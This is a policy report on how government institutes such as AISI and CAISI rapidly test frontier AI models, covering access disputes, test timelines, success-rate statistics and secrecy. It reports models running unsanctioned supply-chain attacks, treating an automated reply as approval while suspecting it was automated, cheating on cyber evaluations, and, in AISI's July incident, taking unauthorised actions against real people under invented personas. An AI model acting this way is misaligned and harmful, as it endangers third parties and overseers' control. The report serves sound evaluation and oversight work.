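Safeguards are the most obvious obstacle for testers. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, it turned off the model's cyber classifiers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the classifiers exist to block supply-chain attacks, and that AISI wanted to see what the model would attempt without them. A second AI system simulated the model's environment, so the model couldn't harm anyone.

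GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Had the classifiers been on, testers might have seen few completed attacks and concluded that the model was well behaved. The exact rates are uncertain because the model may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

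Testers can also miss a capability if their tools are weak or their budget is small. In the December test on AISI's hardened network, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A team that stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of them as failures. AISI thought that better supporting software, more computing time or a human guiding the model could improve the results further, Help Net Security reports. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so their minimum capability may be a little lower than the headline result suggests.

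Finally, the tested version may differ from the public one. OpenAI responded to the December results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI also warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect public use.

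The released model may also be more capable than the one tested, because the developer may keep training it after the testers have finished. If the model is already on sale, the developer may fix the problem during the assessment, and the testers can then no longer reproduce the reported behaviour. Testers should record the exact version and ask the developer to keep that version running until they finish.

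### Fewer safeguards, reasoning records and further training

A version of the model without refusal training saves testers from spending time getting past safeguards. It also makes a failure easier to interpret, because a vague answer about a pathogen is then more likely to reflect a lack of knowledge than evasion.

Reasoning records show how a model arrived at an action. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. Its actions alone could suggest an honest misunderstanding, but in some runs it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a capability test, the same records can show whether a model failed because it lacked a tool, gave up or didn't know the answer. They don't capture everything that goes on inside the model, and Charnock and colleagues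 suggest that developers also disclose what they do to keep written reasoning faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

Testers can use further training, or fine-tuning, to find out whether a capability is absent or only suppressed. A developer may have taught a model to refuse questions about viruses without removing what it knows about them. Testers can train the model on examples of full, cooperative answers and then ask again. This is a realistic test if attackers could do the same, either because they can download the model or because the developer lets customers train it. Testers need to choose the examples carefully, because examples that contain the dangerous information may teach the model the capability being tested for.

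### Depending on what the developer knows

A team with all this access can still get a poor result because it doesn't know how to use the model. The developer knows which settings work best and which supporting software improves performance on long tasks. It also knows the training history. If it removed virology papers from the training data, a low score on virology questions probably reflects a real lack of knowledge. A high score is much weaker evidence of capability if the test questions were in the training data. The developer's earlier results may also show that a strange score has come up before and was caused by a fault in the test.

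Testers who rely on the developer for information lose some independence. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR during one evaluation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but an evaluator can't check it without seeing those results.

A developer's help can limit what testers find, even when it is honest. Suppose an engineer gives testers the developer's best prompt and mentions that the model scored 40% with it. If they get 41%, they will probably assume they have reached the model's limit and stop. To guard against this, they could first test the model with their own settings, then with the developer's, and report both scores. They should also ask for transcripts of the developer's tests, since a summary leaves out failures that its staff considered unimportant.

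Knowledge of earlier incidents can partly substitute for access. AISI based its GPT-6 Astra scenarios on cases in which models had attacked real targets during tests, and found this a valuable way to assess a new model. But some of those cases were public only because OpenAI and Anthropic had described them. AISI also acknowledges that testers need to spot failures no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

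Testers also learn a lot from working with a company's previous models. In September 2026, AISI found that it could not rely on getting access to a company's next model.

### Britain's access to American models

In June a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, shortly before the trouble began.

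On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations. It had not given AISI the model, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ* reports that the company said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to American and foreign partners as soon as possible.

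On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

It is unclear whether the request explains the missing Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it does. The Indian newspaper Mint, retelling Politico's story, writes only that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request". A US official told Politico that testing in the US first was "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early tests of GPT-6 Astra seem inconsistent with that policy, unless US agencies had already finished testing the model.

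The official's reason was that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Others besides Britain were affected. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that CNBC's sources had said in August that the White House was deciding which organisations got early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The US position has a sensible basis, because a model that finds unknown flaws in common software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and every extra group with access is another possible leak. Executive Order 14409 follows similar logic in giving the government 30 days of early access.

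The British government replied that the risks cross borders and that no country can deal with them alone. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and that AISI could still test models representing the industry's main advances. But British officials privately told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

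The American argument supports a short delay better than it supports making AISI wait until US agencies have finished. AISI's testers can use a model while it stays on the developer's servers, and they would report the flaws they found. AISI broke Fable 5's safeguards within hours, so making it wait also deprives the United States of a good second opinion. Both governments could test at the same time.

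On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, while Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III. The next day he confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

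Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until AISI regained access, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But Mythos 5.1 had already been out for more than three weeks when the first report appeared. Narayan's announcement also doesn't establish that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. He didn't list every model under test, and the one he named came from Google, which wasn't part of the request as Politico described it. Ministers seldom give such details. In January, Narayan had refused to provide a "running commentary" on which models AISI tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

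AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so it seems to have access to OpenAI's models again. AISI plans to run the same network test on other companies' models. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risks, and offered AISI's help to companies and other countries.

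None of this gives AISI a right to access the next model. According to The Indian Express, Narayan was asked whether the arrangement with Washington would last and said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Theft, leaks and staff time

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A tester with an unrestricted model could use it to plan a cyberattack. The probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal its size and design to a competitor, and white-box access might help someone reconstruct part of the model. A list of known weaknesses in the safeguards would help any attacker who obtained it.

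Evaluators have had security failures, such as the theft of METR's access key, but developers are vulnerable too. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, giving a few vetted testers access adds little to the risk of theft by a state, although the testers could still leak what they learn.

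Charnock and colleagues propose safeguards that other industries already use. Testers can work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers, with accounts that expire and logs of everything they do. They can sign confidentiality agreements and read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. A secure enclave, protected hardware that lets testers run an analysis without seeing the secrets inside, could allow deeper access. But an enclave still requires everyone to be online at once, which is awkward for a team split between London and San Francisco.

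They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach". The best evidence is that companies have already provided parts of AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, gave AISI and CAISI several versions of Anthropic-style classifiers and other safeguards, along with classifier scores and lists of known weaknesses. The case for AL3 is weaker because AL3 depends on safeguards that nobody has tried at this scale on a leading closed model.

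The proposed safeguard of "least privilege", under which testers see only what their task requires, could also damage an assessment. It works for a planned test with a fixed scope, but testers investigating a suspicion often don't know what they need until they find the first clue. The developer could keep the rule but let the lead approve extra access within an hour, with a log of each request.

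Staff time is harder to protect in an emergency, because the engineers who can explain the model often also have to repair it. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle the testers' requests, and using standard terms so that the two sides don't have to negotiate each time. Developers could go further by creating accounts for named testers in advance, checking every few months that they work, and keeping them switched off until a report arrives.

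## What can be established in hours, days or weeks?

Even testers who can access the model on the first morning have to choose tests that fit their deadline. They can repeat a suspicious conversation within a few hours. Testing whether the model would help a novice in a real laboratory takes months, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

| Time | Method | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
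|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Repeating the reported behaviour, then trying it on older models | The model can do this, and so can any older model that succeeds | Whether other prompts would get something worse |
| Days | Ready-made test sets and questioning by experts | How the model compares with earlier ones at known skills | Skills the tests don't cover or are too easy to measure |
| Days to weeks | Cyber ranges and better elicitation | The model can combine its skills into a whole attack on that network | Whether a model that failed needed more time or better tools, and whether one that succeeded could beat human defenders |
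| Months | Trials with human participants | Whether people do better with the model, if the effect is large enough to detect | Whether the result holds for newer models |

These times assume that the test already exists. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, the simulated company network behind its December results, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. It then tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the network in four days, from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and published the results 18 days later. The two engineers on the invented bank team, who have three days to build a cyber range, would therefore have to adapt an existing one.

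### Hours: repeating the behaviour

The team can quickly try the reported prompts on the suspect model, an older model and a competitor's model. If each answer takes a minute or two, they can collect a hundred from each model in an afternoon.

One successful test can confirm the reported behaviour, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that an ability may not carry over to a different setting. For example, a model that exploits a flaw in one small program may fail against a bank's payment system.

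Someone also has to check how the model succeeded. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Even without cheating, a model can succeed in a way the test wasn't meant to measure. In ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview retrieved the data in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157. The other 69 successes may have taken skill, but they don't show that the model could exploit the flaws the testers had chosen.

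Comparisons with older models also need repeated attempts. If the new model succeeds in nine of ten attempts and the old one in one of ten, luck is a very poor explanation for the difference. Luck could easily explain scores of three and one, because two equally capable models with four successes between them would differ by at least two more than half the time.

A check lasting a day can inform a decision that is easy to reverse. In February 2026, before letting staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic arranged a 24-hour review to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. Anthropic later disclosed in its model card rare cases of its models taking clearly forbidden actions. It also reported that staff had discovered, late in the evaluation, oversights that could have led them to underestimate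 what the model could do.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is necessary, but that control should depend more on releasing a model in stages and monitoring how it behaves in use. This is a good argument for a company that controls who has its model, but it is less help to officials investigating a model already on sale, because they can monitor it only if the developer shares its records.

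### Days: ready-made tests and expert questioning

Ready-made test sets are quick to run because somebody has already written the tasks, automated the marking and recorded how older models did. Within a few days, a team can learn whether a new model is slightly better than the last one or much better.

The tests can become too easy, however. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough to measure the model's ability, according to Cheng and colleagues of Anthropic. The company instead had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and write exploits for them. The results were impressive evidence of its ability, but they gave outsiders no score to compare with other models. Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared within about a month, too late for a team that had to report in April.

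AISI had the same problem with part of its test suite. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A near-perfect score shows that a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure, but not by how much.

In biology, a test set mostly measures what a model can put in writing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI models got just over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The two groups scored about the same on only one test, which required long answers about virology. A team with only the overall result might reasonably expect a large benefit in the laboratory too.

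Experts can ask the model questions that the fixed tests don't include. For example, a virologist who suspects that an answer skips the hard part can ask about it. But experts notice mistakes in the model's answers that a novice would follow, so their success with the model is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

Even planned testing can be inconclusive. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had experts compare the model's help with that of sources and specialists of varying quality, and had biology PhD graduates work on the same scenarios. The company still found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It applied its safeguards anyway, which is sensible when testing can't settle the matter in time.

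### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Cyber ranges take longer than test sets but are closer to a real attack. The best-known cyber range evaluation is AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), which also used test sets.

The tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a hacker has to break into a target and retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task that AISI rates as expert level. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, averaged over five runs.

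The range was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps.

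AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had been given access. AISI did not draw a conclusion about well-defended networks, because the test range had no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office IT section, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment.

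AISI's results appeared six days after Anthropic announced the model, as The Indian Express and others noted, but that gap doesn't show how long the testing took. Anthropic had let outside groups, including government organisations, test the model before the announcement, and AISI has confirmed that it worked with pre-release versions. It hasn't given the dates of the cyber tests. If AISI got the model no earlier than Anthropic's own staff did on 24 February, it had at most seven weeks to test it and write up the results. The work could have taken anywhere from a few days to seven weeks, so the evaluation is poor evidence that it can be done in six days.

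The four days in November are a better guide to how long a range test takes once the range is ready. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours. Run one after another, they would have taken about a week, so AISI must have run several at once. Help Net Security reported a median cost of $168 per attempt, which puts the total for all 12 at around $2,000, less than many experts would charge for four days of work.

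When AISI later retested Mythos Preview, the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that there were two versions of the model, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. AISI's first results apparently came from the early version and the later ones from the stronger version.

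### What can ten attempts prove?

Ten attempts at a 20-hour task leave a wide range of possible success rates. A model with a long-run success rate of 30% will often succeed two or four times in ten attempts, and sometimes one or five. The table gives the long-run rates reasonably compatible with each of several results.

| Result | Compatible long-run success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 | About 11% to 60% |
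| 6 successes in 10 | About 31% to 83% |
| 0 successes in 10 | Up to about 26% |
| 0 successes in 59 | Up to about 5% |
| 12 successes in 12 | At least about 78% |

The first two rows are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by the Wilson method, which is standard for small samples. The other rows give the success rate at which a result that extreme would have only a 5% chance. For example, a model with a 26% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

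The ranges for three and six successes overlap a good deal. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, with nine successes between them, a gap of at least three would still have occurred about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one. The newer version was probably better, but the best evidence is that it also did better on other tests.

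Even if the true success rate is 11% rather than 60%, an attacker who can try ten times has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can't always keep trying, because failures may alert the defenders. Still, an official who hears of a result of three in ten should take the capability seriously without waiting for a more exact figure.

A small number of attempts is most misleading when they all fail. If a team reports "no successes in ten", a minister may think the model is safe, although its success rate could still be as high as one in four. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take 299 attempts without a success. At $168 an attempt, this would cost about $50,000, which a government can afford if it is deciding whether to keep a major product off the market. Time is the harder limit, unless the team can run hundreds of attempts at once.

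The team can save time by varying the number of attempts per task. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once it is precise enough. If a model passes an easy task 20 times in a row, the computers are better used on a task it has passed once.

This arithmetic can't reveal a fault in the test itself. All ten attempts use the same tools, instructions and time limit, so if one of those holds the model back, even a thousand attempts will give a very precise estimate that is too low.

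### Why more computing time or better tools change the result

A model works through a long attack partly by trial and error, and each route it tries uses tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the model reaches its token limit, the test records a failure, even if the next idea would have worked. AISI limited Mythos Preview to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. The model was still getting further as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to improve with more tokens.

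Small improvements also compound over many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model gets each one right 96% of the time, and one mistake ends the attack. The model will complete the attack about 27% of the time. If a better tool raises its success on each step to 98%, it will complete the attack about 52% of the time. Real steps aren't equally difficult, and models can recover from some mistakes, but the example shows how a tool that seems to make little difference can almost double the overall success rate.

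In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview used the standard tools to reach the highest level, running arbitrary code on the target, for 21 of 41 known browser flaws. No other model reached that level with those tools. One of them later did so for two of the flaws, but only with its own specialised software. Testers who had used only the standard tools would have recorded that model as unable to reach the highest level.

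A team short of time should therefore plot the model's progress against the computing time it has used. If progress stopped long before the limit, more time probably won't help, although a different tool might. If the model was still advancing when the test ended, the result shows only the minimum it can do. AISI draws such charts for its ranges. It also found that raising the limits changes how fast the leading models appear to be improving, so a comparison with last year's model is fair only if both had similar limits.

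Expert forecasts are a poor substitute for running the test. AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Models solved it the first time AISI used it.

### Months: trials with people

A trial with human participants measures uplift directly. In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial in a working biology laboratory up to that time.

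A randomised trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 got the internet and the leading AI models, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 got only the internet. They worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Three of the tasks formed the core of a procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught the participants laboratory safety but not how to do the tasks, and the people marking the results didn't know who had used AI.

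Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better at growing cells, the easiest of the three, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

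Even an eight-week trial with 153 people could not settle the question, because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It found no significant difference, but it would probably have missed a moderate benefit.

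The trial is most useful for showing why the models didn't help more. They often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice was unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the weeks, participants with AI lost confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

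This finding, which no team could have reached in three days, is a good reason to be careful with the computer-based result, in which novices with AI did more than three times as well. The studies used different people and tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a model can clearly help someone answer questions about biology without helping them much with laboratory work.

Slow studies produce evidence about older models. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before. The paper came out six months after the last session, and by December 2026 even the newest of these models was more than 15 months old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a leading model could do. An official who cited the trial to dismiss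 a report about a current model would be relying on evidence about its predecessors.

A rapid assessment can use the records of an earlier trial to find where the novices got stuck and which of the model's answers were wrong. A virologist could put the same problems to a new model in a day. If the new model gets them right, one obstacle has probably gone. If it makes the same mistakes, the old result is more likely to hold. Either finding would be more reliable than a guess, though it would not replace a new trial.

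### When testing itself becomes dangerous

A team short of time is likely to reuse old settings, give the model whatever access it might need and let the tests run overnight. Each of these shortcuts can be dangerous when the model is good at hacking and its safeguards are off. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into real systems during tests, and AISI also had an incident that month.

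On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on Saturday 25 July.

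AISI had been comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026).

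AISI calls the test routine and doesn't blame haste, but a hurried team would be even more likely to make the mistakes it describes. Staff had given the agents open internet access to download tools. That had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI admits it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. An error in some of the instructions led agents to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents, so the alert came from a general security system.

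AISI also had a recent warning, because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, yet it did not change its settings in those four days. A nine-person team with a minister waiting would find it even harder to stop and check.

After the alert, AISI halted all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It promised to limit which parts of the internet an agent can reach, to monitor tests as they run and block actions outside their scope, and to check that models can solve each task as intended. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the remaining work. After its own incidents, Anthropic also paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations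 after Claude hacking incidents*.

Such pauses hinder rapid assessment. If someone had reported a dangerous cyber capability in early August, one of the world's most experienced teams would have had to investigate without some of its best tests, or restart those tests before finishing the repairs. Testers should therefore prepare safe versions of their most dangerous tests while nothing urgent is happening.

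The November tests show some of the changes in practice. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran the tests with the internet off, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI separately monitored the models to keep them within the limits of the test. But AISI missed the router error that gave the models a head start when it reviewed the range, which had taken five months to build. A range adapted in three days would probably contain more such errors, and not all of them would be harmless.

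Turning off the internet also makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker could look things up and download tools. A model that fails offline might succeed online. A team can reduce this problem by copying the tools and documents the model is likely to need into the test network beforehand, but it first has to work out what they are. If it doesn't have time, it should run the test offline anyway and tell the decision-maker that the model may be more capable than the result suggests.

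## How does secrecy affect the assessment?

Testers often have to hide their results from people who could help them, including outside experts and sometimes the developer. Testers have good reasons to withhold parts of a report, but officials who withhold all of it because one page is dangerous also withhold the pages others need to find its mistakes.

### Four reasons for secrecy

A report on a suspected capability may contain secrets of four kinds, and each kind usually affects only part of it.

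| Reason for secrecy | What to withhold | What testers could still publish | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The material could help an attacker | Prompts, exploit code, laboratory protocols | Type of harm, success rate, results for other models | After the repair, for an exploit; perhaps never, for a virus |
| It could expose an intelligence source | How the government learned of a threat, and details only that source knew | The general concern and the legal basis for any restriction | When the source is no longer at risk |
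| It belongs to a company | Training methods, unreleased products, customer lists | Model version, test conditions, scores | When the company makes it public |
| It would spoil a test | Questions and answers | Subject, number of questions, marking method, scores | When testers retire the test |

Attack instructions are the clearest case for secrecy. Publishing a model's working method for growing a dangerous virus would do attackers' work for them. But a newspaper could report that AISI's experts had got anthrax instructions out of a chatbot and leave out the instructions themselves. Attackers can still learn from the finding alone which model to try, so testers may have to withhold it while the developer blocks the technique they used.

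A harmless-looking detail can expose an intelligence source. Suppose an agency learns from a hacking group's messages that the group plans to attack one make of water pump. If the agency names the pump, the group could realise that someone is reading its messages. The agency can instead ask the testers to test the model against ten makes of industrial equipment, including that pump, and officials can publish the overall result.

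A tester can usually report how a model performed without revealing how the company built it. But companies would also like to hide embarrassing results, and they can call either kind of material "commercially sensitive".

Test questions lose value once they are published, because models learn from published text. Max Fenkell of Scale, a company that builds tests for AI models, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on familiar questions than on similar new ones. Scale developed a 600-question chemistry test with CAISI and kept the questions secret, but could still announce the results in October. About 30 leading models typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. NIST started its own programme to test models on withheld data in July, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident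 Response Practices*.

### What secrecy costs the testers

The most immediate effect of secrecy is that fewer people can help. A team that needs a second virologist tomorrow can't wait months for a security clearance, so it may have to rely on one opinion. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of missing a particular mistake, four working separately will all miss it only about 6% of the time.

Secrecy also lets mistakes last longer, because outsiders can't look for them. Outsiders know that a misconfigured router helped the OpenAI models in AISI's December test, so they can discount the result a little. An error in a classified benchmark could affect every model the US government tests, and very few people could notice it.

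Some of the dispute over Fable 5 might have ended sooner with a little more openness. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its work had little influence on the decision. Without revealing any prompts, officials could have announced whether CAISI had tried Amazon's rewording, how many times, and on which other models.

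Secrecy does the most direct damage when evidence is kept from the developer, because engineers need to reproduce a fault before they can repair it. In June, Anthropic had only verbal evidence from the government. Withholding a jailbreak from the developer protects very little, since the developer already has the model and is usually the only one who can fix it.

Test questions are an exception, because a developer that sees them could train the model to refuse only those questions. The testers can give the developer a few examples of what went wrong and keep the rest secret to check the fix.

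Secrecy can make it hard to tell how good the testers are. Transformer notes that the developers' documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings only in private. Private reporting is plausible, because OpenAI had credited CAISI with useful discoveries a year earlier. Members of Congress deciding whether to give CAISI more money would want to know which explanation is right.

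### The unpublished US framework

Executive Order 14409 made the cyber benchmark and the threshold for covered models classified, but not the voluntary framework for testing those models. Policymakers therefore expected to see the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

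*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. On 4 August officials briefed a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. According to CBS News, neither these companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or say that it took place. A company can volunteer the information, as Sam Altman did when he said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

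A month later, in September, industry sources told Axios it was still unclear how to approach the government, who would review a model and how officials defined a covered model. The framework also had no public standard for reporting incidents. If the sources were right, some of the uncertainty came from gaps in the rules, and publishing the rules alone would not have removed it.

In June, Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times. CAISI went on testing models and sharing results inside the government. Officials also had it take down an announcement about its work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The framework was finished by August, which made the original reason for the pause much weaker, and that month members of Congress started asking why CAISI was not publishing.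 ABC News reported in November that it had still not resumed publishing its research.

CAISI still publishes advice on methods. In October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. One is for developers to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In November it published draft guidance on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Other testers can use this advice to design better tests, but they can't learn from it how any particular model performed in CAISI's tests.

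### The lawsuit over the framework

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on (Protect Democracy 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*). According to the AI researcher Gary Marcus, the government first responded with 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out (Marcus 2026, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

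Protect Democracy then agreed to a narrower request. The government refused that too on 30 October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The most detailed account of the refusal is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which is based on the government's letter and its index of the records. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The framework is seven pages long and is dated 31 July.

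The letter justifies the refusal on the ground that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cites companies' confidential information, the privacy of internal legal and policy discussions, and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

The claim about national security is hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. That exemption protects only properly classified information, and an official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may include part of the classified threshold. The second explanation would justify removing some passages, but the letter says that no part of any record can be released separately.

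The government has a stronger case for keeping customer lists secret. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners could have a model before its release, and officials say they drew the names from confidential lists the companies had submitted. The index still shows that the earliest messages date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. This supports the press reports that officials approved OpenAI's partners.

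The framework was apparently still unpublished in early December. Officials met six companies on 3 December to set dates for their separate safety accord, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no plan to publish the framework or CAISI's assessments.

### Is the secrecy justified?

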